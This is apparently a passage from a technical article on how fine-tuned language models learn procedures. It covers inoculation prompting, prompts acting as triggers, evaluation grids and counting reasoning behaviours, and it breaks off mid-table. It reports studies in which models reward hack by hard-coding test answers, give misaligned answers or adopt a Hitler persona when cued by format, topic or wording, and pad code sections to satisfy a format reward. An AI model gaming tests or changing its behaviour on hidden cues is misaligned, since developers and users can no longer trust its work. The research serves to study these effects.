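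Comparison with a control model trained without skills gives better evidence. Zhu and colleagues tested a 4-billion-parameter model, without giving it skills, on household tasks of familiar types. It completed 72.7% after training with TrackRL and 58.6% after the same kind of reinforcement learning without skills. When both versions were first fine-tuned on demonstrations, the figures were 96.1% and 93.6%, so most of that success did not depend on having skills during reinforcement learning.

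## When the training prompt becomes a trigger

Suppose all the developer's demonstrations begin with the same line, "You are the diagnostics assistant for the operations team." The line doesn't ask for several explanations, so the developer sees no reason to delete it. The model could learn to explore whenever it has a fault to diagnose, or only when this line comes first. Both rules reduce the loss equally, because every fault in the training data comes with the line. The difference appears only when a user asks about a slow server and the line is missing.

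Researchers have studied this problem mostly with simple traits, such as answering in Spanish. Much of the evidence comes from inoculation prompting, a technique intended to exploit it.

### Asking for the unwanted trait during training

Training data often teach a model an unwanted trait along with a useful one. In inoculation prompting, the developer adds a request for the unwanted trait to the training examples and removes it at test time. The model should then show less of that trait than if it had been trained without the request.

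In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on school mathematics questions with answers in Spanish and in capital letters. After ordinary training, the model used both Spanish and capitals on unrelated chat questions. They trained another copy with the system message (text a developer places before the user's messages) "You always speak in Spanish." When tested without that message, this copy almost never answered in Spanish but still often used capitals. When the training message asked for capitals instead, the model still often answered in Spanish but rarely used capitals.

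Their explanation is that the request makes the trait less surprising, which leaves less for training to change. The loss for one token is −log p, where p is the probability the model gives it, and the pressure to raise that token's score is proportional to 1 − p. If a Spanish word has a probability of 0.01 without the request and 0.90 with it, the pressure falls from 0.99 to 0.10. Capitals are still improbable, so the model keeps learning to use them. In a related experiment on insecure code, a prompt that described the code's flaws worked, but a similarly worded placebo that didn't mention them did not.

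Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tested the same idea independently in *Inoculation Prompting*. In one experiment, they trained Qwen-2-7B on programs that passed the one visible test by hard-coding its answer. When the training prompts asked for such programs, the model later wrote general solutions more often and hard-coded ones less often than a model trained without the request. Four unrelated instructions, including one not to write any C#, worked much less well. Wichers and colleagues concluded that changing the prompt between training and test does not by itself explain their results.

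A developer teaching a procedure can apply this technique by accident. Leaving "list several explanations and test each" in every demonstration treats exploration the way Tan and colleagues treated Spanish. If the model already explores when asked, it has little left to learn from the training, and how often it explores unprompted may barely change. But the effect can be partial. In the experiment by Liu, He and colleagues, models trained with the skill in their input kept most of their improvement on household and shopping tasks when the skill was missing at test time.

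### Prompts that have nothing to do with the trait

In the LessWrong post *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, Riché and Warncke (2026) asked how much of the benefit of inoculation prompting comes from the change of prompt between training and testing. They call a trait conditionalised to a pattern if, after fine-tuning, the model shows the trait substantially more with that pattern than with varied prompts that lack it. Any fixed text can cause conditionalisation, which can suppress everything the data teach when that text is absent, whereas ideal inoculation suppresses only the trait that the prompt describes.

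They replicated and extended seven experimental setups, each with a wanted and an unwanted trait. Within a setup, they trained models on the same answers but changed the text that came first: a neutral prompt, a fixed inoculation prompt, many rephrasings of that prompt, or an irrelevant prompt such as "Venus is the only planet that spins clockwise." They checked beforehand that the irrelevant prompts did not elicit the traits. If training with the sentence about Venus makes a trait rarer in testing, the sentence's meaning can't be the reason.

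In one setup, Riché and Warncke used about 10,000 general requests, answered by a model they had told to show two traits at once. For one pair, they wanted to keep French and suppress capitals. They trained with a single fixed request for capitals and tested with no added prompt. The model almost entirely stopped answering in French, although they had not mentioned French in the training prompt. The same happened to poetic answers when they tried to suppress scepticism.

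Using many rephrasings of the request brought the wanted traits back while the unwanted ones stayed rare, probably because no single wording was left for the model to associate with French. In most other setups, the unwanted trait returned as well.

The table shows how Riché and Warncke graded the evidence. They present their measurements mainly as graphs, so the grades are less precise than rates would be.

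| Setup | Irrelevant prompts suppress traits | A fixed inoculation prompt reduces both traits | Rephrasing restores some of the wanted trait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs of styles, such as French and playful | Strong | Strong | Strong |
| Spanish and capitals | No, the opposite on new tasks | Strong | Strong |
| Bad medical advice | Moderate | Strong | Strong |
| Insecure code | Moderate | Strong | Strong |
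| Reward hacking | Moderate | Strong | Strong |
| Python problems | Inconclusive | Inconclusive | Inconclusive |
| Persuasive but toxic replies | Moderate | Moderate | Inconclusive |

The setups for medical advice, insecure code and reward hacking (gaming the stated measure of success) concern emergent misalignment, in which models trained on one narrow kind of bad behaviour also tend to behave badly in unrelated situations. Here the "wanted" trait is the narrow behaviour in the training data, and the unwanted trait is the general misbehaviour.

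The insecure-code setup also included a comparison without inoculation. Riché and Warncke trained one model under the default system message of Qwen, Alibaba's family of models, and another under "You are a helpful assistant." They tested both under the second message. The model trained under the Qwen message showed significantly less misalignment, although neither message mentions code or bad behaviour. This may be the most worrying result in the post for someone counting a procedure's steps, because few testers would consider swapping one bland system message for another a change to the experiment.

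The evidence has clear weaknesses. Each point in the graphs comes from one training run, and the models were weaker than those in some of the original experiments. In the Spanish setup, irrelevant prompts made the traits spread more, which contradicts the general pattern. Some inoculation prompts were also instructions to do exactly what the data demonstrated, which can leave the model with almost nothing to learn. A trait's absence at test is then weak evidence of selective suppression.

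Riché and Warncke themselves conclude that conditionalisation explains part of the published effect, that its size varies with the setup, and that where inoculation works well, its effect is mostly genuine. *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* supports the last point. In 6.9-billion-parameter models, strong inoculation reduced emergent misalignment from about 7% to 0.2–0.3%, and prompts that elicited the trait worked better than placebos. Some of the protection remained even when the inoculation prompt was present at test, which would be surprising if training had only made the misbehaviour conditional on that prompt.

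### Format, topic and wording as cues

In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) looked for cues that trigger misaligned answers in models that seemed free of emergent misalignment. They trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary helpful conversation. The resulting model gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of plain questions, but the rate was 22.3% when they used a system message to request answers in a Python string. The message specified only a format, but that format resembled the insecure code in the training data.

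The topic can also be a cue. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were for fish and contained poison. The model gave no misaligned answers to a user who was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

In another experiment, researchers trained GPT-4.1 on a small set of answers matching Adolf Hitler's biography, mixed with 3,000 harmless examples. The system message throughout training was "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". When tested with that message, the model identified itself as Hitler almost every time, but it seldom did so without a system message. The message "Never adopt any unexpected characters" also triggered the persona at a substantial rate, so the shared words mattered even when the meaning was reversed. All these tests kept an unusual answer format from the biographical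 examples. Without that format, the researchers saw no unusual behaviour, which suggests the model needed more than one cue.

The results also varied greatly between training runs. When the system message was "When roleplaying, be funny!", some of the fine-tuned models never called themselves Hitler and others did so in up to 90% of answers. Testing only one fine-tuned model can therefore give a misleading picture of the training method.

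The source of the demonstrations may also matter. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on deliberately false trivia answers written either by GPT-4.1 itself or by Qwen3-32B. Under the exact training prompt, 11.6% of its answers to unrelated questions were misaligned after training on its own text, compared with 21.6% after training on Qwen's. In a similar experiment, training on a model's own text also led to less misalignment for DeepSeek-V3.1, but not for Qwen3-32B. This is indirect evidence that a procedure copied from a stronger model may depend more on the training prompt than one learned from the model's own successful attempts.

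Most of these rates measure misbehaviour that the training data did not contain. A procedure does appear in the demonstrations, so it may carry over to new prompts more easily. The French and Spanish experiments are a closer comparison because the training answers showed those traits directly.

In the server example, an unprompted rate of 65% could come from a test that deleted the instruction but kept the system message and the layout of the demonstrations. If the model explored in only 20% of runs when users described faults in their own words, training would have raised the rate in those runs by 8 points rather than 53. A developer might also make the opposite mistake, measuring 12% without the training prompt and deciding that training had failed, when the model explores in most runs that include the prompt.

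### A proposed grid of prompts

A tester can separate these possibilities by running the same tasks with five different inputs:

- the original prompt, copied exactly from the training data
- a paraphrase of it
- an irrelevant prompt of equal length
- no prompt
- an instruction to answer directly, without listing or testing alternatives

This grid is a proposal, and none of the experiments described here ran all of it. Dubiński and colleagues came closest in their trivia experiment, which tested the original system prompt, a similar one, one with the opposite meaning, and no system prompt. They counted misaligned answers rather than the steps of a procedure.

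The percentages below are invented for a case where the training prompt is the line about the diagnostics assistant, which does not ask for exploration. Each row after the first shows a fine-tuned model that has learned something different.

| What training produced | Original prompt | Paraphrase | Irrelevant prompt | No prompt | "Answer directly" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model, for comparison | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 3 |
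| Almost nothing | 14 | 13 | 12 | 12 | 3 |
| Exploring in general | 66 | 65 | 64 | 65 | 8 |
| Exploring after this exact line | 66 | 20 | 14 | 12 | 3 |
| Exploring in this role, however worded | 66 | 62 | 14 | 12 | 3 |
| Exploring after any system message | 66 | 65 | 60 | 14 | 5 |
| Exploring even when told not to | 66 | 65 | 65 | 64 | 60 |

Four of the six fine-tuned models have an unprompted rate of 12% to 14%, but only one of them failed to learn. Testing with the original prompt identifies that model. Testing with a paraphrase shows whether the others respond to the original's wording or its meaning, and testing with an irrelevant prompt shows whether any text in that position is enough. If the rate with irrelevant text is well below the rate with no prompt, the text may be distracting the model or making the input look unlike the training data.

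Telling the model to answer directly tests whether the user can switch the procedure off. If the model still explores in 60% of runs, the habit is strong but overrides the user's instruction. The instruction should avoid words from the training prompt, given what happened with "Never adopt any unexpected characters".

To measure how much the model depends on the original prompt, let R be the rate of exploring, with subscript 0 for the untrained model and 1 for the fine-tuned one:

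cue effect = [R₁(original) − R₁(none)] − [R₀(original) − R₀(none)]

For the model that explores after the exact line, the cue effect is (66 − 12) − (12 − 12), or 54 points. With 200 independent runs per cell, the 95% interval extends about 10 points either way. Subtracting the untrained model's gap matters most when the training prompt contains an instruction to explore. The untrained model would then also explore more with the prompt, so a large gap after training may only reflect ordinary instruction following. The cue effect would be the change in that gap from before training to after.

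The tester should use several paraphrases of the training prompt and several irrelevant prompts, and report the spread as well as the average, because small changes in wording can affect the result. Wichers and colleagues found that changing "Behave as if the above solution is correct" to "Respond as if..." made an inoculation prompt much less effective. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* reports that similarity to the training prompt's wording only partly predicts which prompts bring a suppressed trait back. Prompts are more likely to do so if they produce internal activity in the model similar to what the training prompt produces.

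Riché and Warncke warn that even when a test leaves the system message empty, the special markers around it can act as cues. Some software also inserts a default message when the tester supplies none, so it helps to check the exact text that reaches the model.

The grid changes only the prompt, so a model that explores whenever it sees a support ticket would look the same as one that explores in general. Running every prompt with two formats, two subjects and both models would take 40 cells, or 8,000 runs at 200 per cell. A smaller design would run the full grid in the training format, then repeat only the test without a prompt on plain emails and on a different subject, such as a fall in sales.

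If the grid shows that the model depends on a fixed prompt, the developer can train another copy with many rephrasings of that prompt, or with the prompt removed. If the new copy follows the procedure more often when unprompted, that would suggest that training with the fixed wording had made the original less likely to do so.

### Behaviour that was already available

An older experiment seems to suggest the opposite, because a large difference between training and test did surprisingly little harm. In *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024) studied models that had learned only to continue text. Such a model may respond to a question with more questions. The usual fix is instruction tuning, which trains the model on instructions paired with good responses.

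Hewitt and colleagues deleted the instructions and trained only on the responses, which they call response tuning. Instruction tuning teaches a model p(y | x), the probability of a response y given an instruction x, while response tuning teaches only p(y), because the training data no longer pairs responses with instructions. The 7-billion-parameter OLMo and Llama-2 models they tested still followed instructions afterwards. A judge preferred the response-tuned models' answers to those of an instruction-tuned version in over 40% of comparisons, where 50% would mean equal quality. Before tuning, the models won fewer than 10%.

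The models must already have had some grasp of which answers suit which instructions. Hewitt and colleagues found that, before any tuning, the models gave a good response to an instruction a higher probability than a good response to a different one. But the models gave even higher probabilities to text that wasn't a good response at all. Training on responses seems to have made answers more likely than that other text, so the models' existing ability to match answers to instructions showed in their output.

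Very simple changes can have a similar effect. Hewitt and colleagues added three handwritten rules to Llama-2-7B. The rules made the model steadily more likely to stop, made a fixed list of words less likely, and discouraged repetition. They contain no information about how to follow instructions, but the model with these rules beat an instruction-tuned version in about 24% of comparisons. This result shows only that a small change can be enough to bring out capable behaviour. Hewitt and colleagues don't claim that fine-tuning learns these rules.

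In another of their experiments, which has something in common with conditionalisation, they trained models on a single task, such as writing a poem from its title or solving school mathematics problems. The model trained on mathematics mostly answered a request for tiramisu with a normal-looking recipe, and the model trained on poems did not turn every answer into a poem. The models performed the trained task mainly on inputs that resembled it and followed general instructions elsewhere.

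Both findings make sense if the behaviors that survive a change of prompt depend partly on what the model was already inclined to do. No one has tested this directly for procedures, but if it's true, a familiar habit, such as listing possible causes, should carry over more easily than an unusual one, such as calculating weighted totals. Exploring in the server example may be a familiar habit, since the untrained model usually explored when asked.

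The developer could check this by starting the original model's answer with "There are several possible causes" and letting it continue. If the model then tests each cause against the logs, it could already do the later steps before fine-tuning, and much of what fine-tuning had to teach was how to open the answer.

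## Counting checks and changes of course in mathematical reasoning

Most of the experiments so far measured task scores or simple traits, and few counted the steps the training was supposed to teach. Research on mathematical reasoning comes closer to the counts the four-cell test needs. A model's written reasoning, called a trace, often shows it checking a result or giving up on an approach.

Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, counted checks and changes of course in models that were learning to play Countdown. In this game, the player combines a few numbers using basic arithmetic to reach a target. With 25, 30, 3 and 4 and a target of 32, one solution is (30 − 25 + 3) × 4.

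### Four behaviours and how a judge counts them

Gandhi and colleagues chose four behaviours that are easy to recognise and differ from working straight through to an answer. The examples in the table are invented for the puzzle above.

| Behaviour | What the model does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | Compares a result with what the problem requires | "30 + 4 − 3 is 31, which is not 32" |
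| Backtracking | Abandons a failing approach and tries another | "Adding won't get there, so I'll try multiplying" |
| Subgoal setting | Names an intermediate result to aim for | "First I'll try to make 8" |
| Backward chaining | Reasons from the target back to the given numbers | "32 is 8 × 4, so I need 8 from 25, 30 and 3" |

The categories overlap. The last example works backwards from the target and also uses 8 as an intermediate goal, so a judge could count it in both.

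The judge, GPT-4o-mini, received four questions about each trace, one per behaviour, with examples of what to look for, and reported the number of distinct occurrences. Gandhi and colleagues then averaged the counts over the traces. They don't report comparing the judge's counts with human ones, so its error rates are unknown. If one trace in ten contains 20 checks and the other nine contain none, the average is two per trace, the same as if every trace contained two. So a tester who wants to know how often a model checks its work also needs the share of traces with at least one check.

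Before any training on the game, Qwen-2.5-3B showed all four behaviours more often than Llama-3.2-3B and Llama-3.1-70B. The latter is more than twenty times Qwen's size and rarely backtracked. The paper gives these results in a chart without numbers and doesn't print the models' prompt, so the results can't be used as exact unprompted rates.

Both 3B models then went through 250 steps of reinforcement learning that rewarded correct solutions. They started with similarly low scores, but Qwen reached about 60% and Llama only about 30%. Qwen's improvement coincided with more checking and backtracking, while Llama showed little of either throughout.

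### Demonstrations with wrong answers

To find out whether the behaviours caused the difference, Gandhi and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet solve 1,200 Countdown puzzles in each of five styles. One style used all four behaviours, one used only backtracking, and three combined backtracking with one of the others. They told Claude not to use any behaviour outside the given style. They then fine-tuned both models on 1,000 solutions in each style and repeated the reinforcement learning. Llama now performed as well as the original Qwen or better.

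As two controls, they fine-tuned Llama on solutions with no real reasoning. One set left the reasoning empty, and the other filled it with placeholder tokens to match the length of the demonstrations with all four behaviours. Both versions scored about 30–35% after reinforcement learning, roughly the same as the original Llama, so extra length alone doesn't explain the improvement.

Placeholder tokens are a poor match for ordinary reasoning, but another experiment had a better control. Gandhi and colleagues trained separate copies of Llama on two sets of mathematical web text, one rich in the four behaviours and one with very few, each with 8.3 million tokens and in the same format. After reinforcement learning, the copy trained on the rich set did about as well as Qwen, while the other improved little. The sets may still have differed in other ways, because a model rewrote both and was told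 to include the behaviours in only one.

The most surprising result was that Llama did as well after training on demonstrations with wrong final answers as after training on ones with correct answers. The demonstrations with wrong answers still contained all four behaviours. But some steps can be right even when the final answer is wrong. "That makes 31, not 32" is a valid check even if the solver later gives up and answers 31. The demonstrations could therefore have taught checks that work, and the reinforcement learning could then have strengthened the ones that led to correct answers. So the result doesn't show that imitating the wording of checks, without checking anything, would have been enough.

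During reinforcement learning, the Llama model that had learned all four behaviours from demonstrations began to check and backtrack more often, but it set fewer subgoals and worked backwards less. Counting the behaviours before and after this training would therefore lead to different conclusions about which steps the model had learned.

A model can also continue a behaviour after it stops describing it in words. Early on, Qwen wrote remarks such as "8*35 is 280 which is too high". Later it tried one combination after another until it found a correct one, without commenting on the failures. A judge looking for explicit checks would probably record a decline, although the model must still have been comparing its results with the target in some way to stop at a correct one.

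### Five instructions and a missing cell

Taveekitworachai and colleagues used GPT-4.1-mini to count the same four behaviours in responses from their five copies of Qwen2.5-7B, each trained by reinforcement learning under a different instruction. They also used it to label whether each response contained a particular activity, such as planning or writing code.

The table shows how many of the 811 responses contained the activity the instruction requested. The last two columns give average accuracy in per cent on five benchmarks, including a coding test that the counts exclude. The untrained model's accuracy was 40.6% without an instruction.

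| Instruction | Untrained, no instruction | Untrained, instructed | Trained, instructed | Accuracy, untrained, instructed | Accuracy, trained, instructed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think step by step | 711 | 716 | 764 | 39.3 | 47.0 |
| Plan first | 652 | 733 | 759 | 37.9 | 45.6 |
| Write code | 193 | – | 602 | 37.5 | 46.6 |
| Recall knowledge | 626 | – | 720 | 40.2 | 44.0 |
| Use examples | 77 | – | 57 | 26.1 | 47.6 |

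The dashes replace counts that are hard to trust. Some of the published totals for the untrained model under those three instructions are above 811, which is impossible if each of the 811 responses received a yes-or-no label.

Taveekitworachai and colleagues put the training instruction before every test question, so the counts for the trained models are prompted rates. In the four-cell notation, the study has U₀, P₀ and P₁ but not U₁. The researchers wanted to learn whether different instructions lead models to internalise different behaviours. The trained models may well have done so, but a model that planned only when instructed to would have produced the same counts.

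The study can show whether training made the models follow the instruction more often. For planning, the rate rose from 90.4% (733 of 811 questions) to 93.6%, but even this small increase is doubtful. On the 198 questions from GPQA, a science benchmark, the untrained model's accuracy and average response length (534.29 tokens) were exactly the same under all five instructions and with no instruction. The instructions probably didn't reach the model on those questions, in which case 90.4% understates how often it plans when asked.

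All five trained copies, not just the one trained to plan, also planned more often than the untrained model did without an instruction. The copy trained to think step by step planned in 741 responses.

The contrast is clearer for code. The copy trained to write code did so in 602 responses, and the other four did so in 14 to 34. But the copy trained to write code often solved the problem in ordinary language and then added a code section containing only a comment that no code was necessary. The format reward accepts such sections, and the judge may have accepted some of them too, so 602 could overstate how often the model used code to solve problems.

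The most accurate copy was trained to use examples, but it used them less often than the untrained model did without an instruction. It also made fewer explicit checks across all responses, 98 compared with the untrained model's 195. Its accuracy gain therefore did not come from using examples more often or from more visible checking.

The counts of subgoals and backward chaining may be swapped, because the paper prints the judge's prompts for these two behaviours under each other's headings. The researchers counted 9 cases of subgoals and 1,707 of backward chaining in the untrained model, and concluded that backward chaining was by far the most common of the four behaviours. If the prompts were also swapped in the analysis, the 1,707 cases are subgoals, which seems more plausible for ordinary solutions to mathematics problems.

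A smaller model, Qwen2.5-3B, kept only the response format after training under the planning instruction. It wrote an average of nine tokens per answer on all three mathematics benchmarks and solved none of the problems. Taveekitworachai and colleagues attribute this to the reward for correct formatting.

### Where each step occurs in the trace

*Schoenfeld's Anatomy of Mathematical Reasoning by Language Models* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2025) records the order of the steps, which the counts so far don't show, by labelling every sentence of a trace. The labels come from Alan Schoenfeld, who studied students and mathematicians thinking aloud as they solved problems and divided their work into episodes according to what they were trying to do.

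Li and colleagues use eight labels: read, analyse, plan, explore, implement, verify, monitor and answer. "Implement" covers calculation and other work on a chosen approach. "Monitor" covers remarks about progress, such as "this is getting messy". "Plan" covers committing to a step, such as "Next I'll calculate the sum", while "explore" covers raising a possibility without committing to it, such as "maybe the sequence repeats".

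They collected 410,991 sentences from 15 models' responses to 100 olympiad-level problems and had GPT-5 label them. GPT-5 saw a guidebook and the preceding text with its labels. It agreed with human labels on 86.3% of sentences from nine of the problems. (The paper puts this human-labelled set at 7,067 sentences, but its table of errors adds up to 7,799, the number that reproduces the 86.3%.)

The same table shows that GPT-5 recognised 91% of the exploring sentences but only 75% of the planning ones. It mislabelled 1.2% of non-exploring sentences as exploring. Such errors could account for all of the exploring found in Qwen-2.5-32B, which made up 0.9% of its tokens, but not for the 10.9% in a model of the same size trained on another model's reasoning.

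To plot where each label occurs, Li and colleagues divide every trace into 25 equal parts and calculate

share of label c in part b = (tokens with label c in part b) / (tokens with label c in the whole trace)

In a trace of 5,000 tokens, each part has 200. If the model spends 300 tokens exploring and 240 of them fall in the first five parts, 80% of its exploring takes place in the first fifth of the trace. On average, the reasoning models did most of their analysing, planning and exploring near the start, calculated in the middle, and verified more and more towards the end.

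In the server example, a late peak in exploring would suggest that the model often named a cause before exploring. But if the model explored only at the start in half the traces and only at the end in the other half, the average curve would look the same as if it had explored at both points in every trace. So the developer would still need to check the order within each trace.

Exploring can appear to increase or decrease depending on whether the tester measures its share of tokens or the number of tokens. L1, a method for shortening responses, raised the share of exploring tokens in a 1.5-billion-parameter model's responses from 13.2% to 15.1%. But the responses became so much shorter that the number of exploring tokens fell from 1,309 to 369 per response.

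The choice of problems can matter even more. In reasoning mode, Qwen-3-32B spent 10.5% of its tokens on verification when solving the olympiad problems and 55.9% when solving primary-school word problems. Testing a model on the olympiad problems before fine-tuning and on the word problems afterwards could therefore show a large gain even if the training had no effect.

Li and colleagues also tested which patterns predicted a correct answer, using 500 traces from five models. Traces with a larger share of exploring were more often wrong. Correct answers were more common when the model followed exploring with monitoring or further analysis, and less common when it went straight from exploring to an answer. These are only correlations, and the statistical model did not include problem difficulty. Hard problems probably cause both more exploring and more mistakes.

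### Changes of course that seldom raise accuracy

The main objection to counting these behaviours is that they may not improve the answer. In *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026) tested this by studying "Aha!" moments in more than a million traces. In these moments, a model writes something like "Wait, let's re-evaluate" and then appears to correct itself.

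They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B by reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, cryptic crossword clues and Rush Hour puzzles, in which the player slides vehicles aside to free a car. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1-8B on mathematics only. At regular intervals during training, they tested each model on a fixed set of up to 500 problems, with eight attempts per problem at each of four temperature settings, which control how random the output is.

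A trace counts as containing a reasoning shift only if it has an explicit cue, such as "wait", "I misread" or "dead end", and materially revises the earlier reasoning, for example by rejecting a hypothesis or changing the method. This excludes cues without a revision, such as "Wait, let me write that more neatly", and changes of method without a cue. A program searched for cues, and GPT-4o judged the traces that had one. Doubtful cases counted as no shift.

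The judge's labels matched the majority of human annotators on 18 of 20 examples. Pairs of annotators agreed only about 70% of the time, so the definition is hard to apply consistently. Human annotators found no shifts in 100 responses without cues, which suggests the initial search missed few.

Overall, 6.3% of the traces contained a shift. The table gives percentages.

| Model and task | Traces with a shift | Accuracy with a shift | Accuracy without |
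|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B, crosswords | 1.2 | 20.1 | 9.6 |
| Qwen 1.5B, mathematics | 2.6 | 14.4 | 32.7 |
| Qwen 1.5B, Rush Hour | 14.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Qwen 7B, mathematics | 1.5 | 28.2 | 66.1 |
| Llama 8B, mathematics | 5.0 | 28.2 | 45.7 |

For the smallest model, d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro report an overall accuracy of 2.6% for traces with a shift and 16.4% for traces without one. This comparison is misleading because more than 80% of that model's shifted traces came from Rush Hour, which it almost never solved. The mathematics results are better evidence, and they show lower accuracy for shifted traces in all three models.

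Some of that difference arises because models change course more often on hard problems. To allow for this, the researchers used a regression that compares attempts at the same problem. In mathematics, the 1.5B model's attempts with a shift were 8.3 percentage points less likely to be correct after this adjustment, compared with 18.4 points before it. Differences between problems therefore seem to explain more than half of the raw gap. In crosswords, attempts with a shift were 3.3 points more likely to be correct after the adjustment, but this could easily be due to chance.

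The researchers also looked for conditions under which shifts helped. Shifts did not become useful later in training. Nor did they reliably help when the model was uncertain, which the researchers measured by entropy:

H = −Σ p(v) log p(v)

where p(v) is the probability of each possible next token v. Entropy is high when the model spreads its probability over many tokens. In the most uncertain fifth of the mathematics traces, those with a shift were 7.4 points less accurate. After adjustment for the problem and other factors, this difference was indistinguishable from zero.

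A formal "Aha!" moment has a much stricter definition. It applies to one problem at one stage of training, and it has three requirements:

- At every earlier stage, the model's success rate on the problem was below δ₁.
- At every earlier stage, its rate of shifts on the problem was below δ₂.
- At the current stage, P(correct | shift) − P(correct) is greater than δ₃.

These moments were rare, even when the researchers loosened the thresholds. But the standard value of all three thresholds is 0.125, and with eight attempts per stage, a rate below 0.125 must be zero. One early success or shift therefore rules out the problem at every later stage. This makes sense for studying sudden insight, but earlier shifts shouldn't matter to a developer who wants a model to abandon failing approaches regularly.

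The 6.3% figure is also a poor guide to how often other models change course. The test prompts invited the models to check their work and try again, so it is closer to a prompted rate than an unprompted one. But the mathematics prompt also limited responses to 750 tokens, which may force a model to finish with its first approach. The reasoning models that Li and colleagues studied averaged about 9,000 to 13,000 tokens on harder problems. The results for DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model, don't resolve this because the paper's text gives its shift rate as 0.25% or less, while the main results table gives 4.96%.

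### Why a low success rate doesn't show harm

Comparing attempts at the same problem controls for the problem's difficulty, but not for other differences between the attempts. A model is more likely to change course when its current approach is failing, and those attempts would often have failed anyway.

Suppose a model attempts one problem 1,000 times. In 800 attempts it finds a workable approach, never changes course and is right in 480. In the other 200 it reaches a dead end. It changes course in 100 of these, of which 25 are correct, and carries on in the other 100, of which 5 are correct. Changing course makes success at a dead end five times as likely. Yet across all 1,000 attempts, only 25% of those with a change of course are correct, compared with 54% (485 of 900) of those without one.

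These numbers are invented, and real shifts may be much less useful. But the example shows that shifts could still help despite the negative association in mathematics. The data do rule out the simple argument that a model must be reasoning better because it often writes "wait".

In the same study, the researchers also triggered reconsideration themselves. They queried the 1.5B model a second time with the added text "Wait, we need to reconsider. Let's think this through step by step." Accuracy in mathematics rose from 32.2% to 40.6%, with 50,574 answers changing from wrong to right and 23,500 from right to wrong. In crosswords, it rose by only 0.45 points. Reconsidering can evidently help this model with mathematics, but this comparison doesn't separate the effect of the added words from the effect of having more space to work through the problem.

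### Tracking the chance of success along a trace

To test a single step more directly, researchers can stop the trace just before and just after it, let the model finish many times from each point, and compare how often it reaches the right answer. Doing this throughout a trace shows where the chance of success rises or falls. Bogdan and colleagues (2025), cited by Li and colleagues, use a related method to measure the counterfactual importance of each sentence. The percentages below are invented for the Countdown puzzle with the target of 32.

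| Last thing the model wrote | Chance of a correct answer |
|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 40% |
| "30 + 4 − 3 is 31" | 25% |
| "31 is not 32" | 27% |
| "32 is 8 × 4, so I need 8 from the others" | 85% |
| "30 − 25 + 3 is 8, and 8 × 4 is 32" | 98% |
| "That matches the target" | 98% |

Working backwards from 32 raised the chance of success by 58 points, so this step clearly mattered. The first check seems to have added only 2 points, but that understates its effect. The 25% before the check already includes all the continuations in which the model goes on to make it. If q is the chance that it makes the check at that point, then

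chance before = q × (chance with the check) + (1 − q) × (chance without it)

and therefore

chance with − chance before = (1 − q) × (chance with − chance without)

Suppose the model makes the check 90% of the time, and its chance of success is 27% with the check and 7% without it. Before the model makes or skips the check, its chance of success is 0.9 × 27% + 0.1 × 7%, or 25%. The measured chance therefore rises by only 2 points when the model makes the check, even though making the check rather than skipping it adds 20 points.

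This matters especially for a procedure that a model has learned well. The more reliably the model carries out a step, the less the chance of success appears to change when it does so. The tester should therefore compare continuations that contain the step with continuations that don't. If the model almost never omits the step, the tester may have to replace it with a different sentence, although an unnatural sentence could itself disrupt the reasoning.

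The last check in the table changed nothing because the answer was already right. To find out whether the model can catch a mistake there, the tester could replace the correct working with "30 − 25 + 4 is 9, and 9 × 3 is 27". If the model still wrote "That matches the target", it would be writing the words of a check without comparing the result to the target.

The method needs many completions. With 100 at each of two points, the 95% interval around the difference extends up to 14 percentage points either way, and narrowing that to 5 takes about 770 at each. In practice, a tester would count a behaviour in all the traces but measure its effect in only a sample of them. The tester also needs to know the correct answer, which for the slow server means using faults with a known cause.

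### Counting against opportunities

A model can learn a step that doesn't help it. If a developer trains a model to abandon failing approaches, and it then abandons them more often without being told to, that is evidence of learning even if its accuracy stays the same. Accuracy matters when the developer claims that the new behaviour is useful.

The raw frequency of backtracking can be misleading even as evidence of learning, because a better model may need to backtrack less. Suppose an untrained model reaches 200 dead ends in a set of test problems and abandons 40 of them. After fine-tuning, it reaches only 50 and abandons 35. The model now changes course less often, but the share of dead ends it abandons has risen from 20% to 70%. The tester should also count how often the model abandons an approach that would have worked, since a model that constantly changes course would abandon a high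 share of its dead ends too.

This requires a way to identify dead ends that doesn't depend on what the model writes about them. In Countdown, a program can identify them exactly. For example, once the model has combined 30 and 4 into 34, the program can try every way of using 34 with the remaining 25 and 3 and find that none makes 32.

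## Exploration before an answer

An agent that searches files or logs has to decide after each step whether to look further or answer. Training it on demonstrations of exploring may teach it to explore without teaching it when to stop. In the server example, suppose the agent has found that the slowdown begins and ends with the backup and didn't occur on the one day the backup failed to run. If it then opens twenty more log files before naming the backup as the cause, it still meets the developer's criterion for exploring. The extra steps also cost money, because at each step the model usually has to reprocess everything the agent has read so far.

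### Forcing an answer after every step

Choi, Han and Lee (2026), in *JET*, studied when agents stop exploring as they answer questions about code repositories. One question is how a program finds the right version of Python on different operating systems. The agent can search for text, open files and run read-only commands, making up to 29 tool calls before it has to answer. A judge then compares its answer with a reference answer and scores it for correctness, completeness, relevance, clarity and reasoning.

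With a score on a scale, there is no single step at which the answer becomes right. Choi and colleagues therefore take the record of a run up to each step and instruct the agent to answer immediately, without using any more tools. They collect three such answers per step, and the model GPT-6 Luna scores them. If S̄ᵢ is the mean score after step i, the golden step is

i* = the earliest i at which S̄ᵢ is highest

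They call the tool calls after the golden step over-exploration.

In the invented run below, an agent has to explain how the slow server's software schedules its backups. Scores are out of 50.

| Step | What the agent has just done | Forced answers | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
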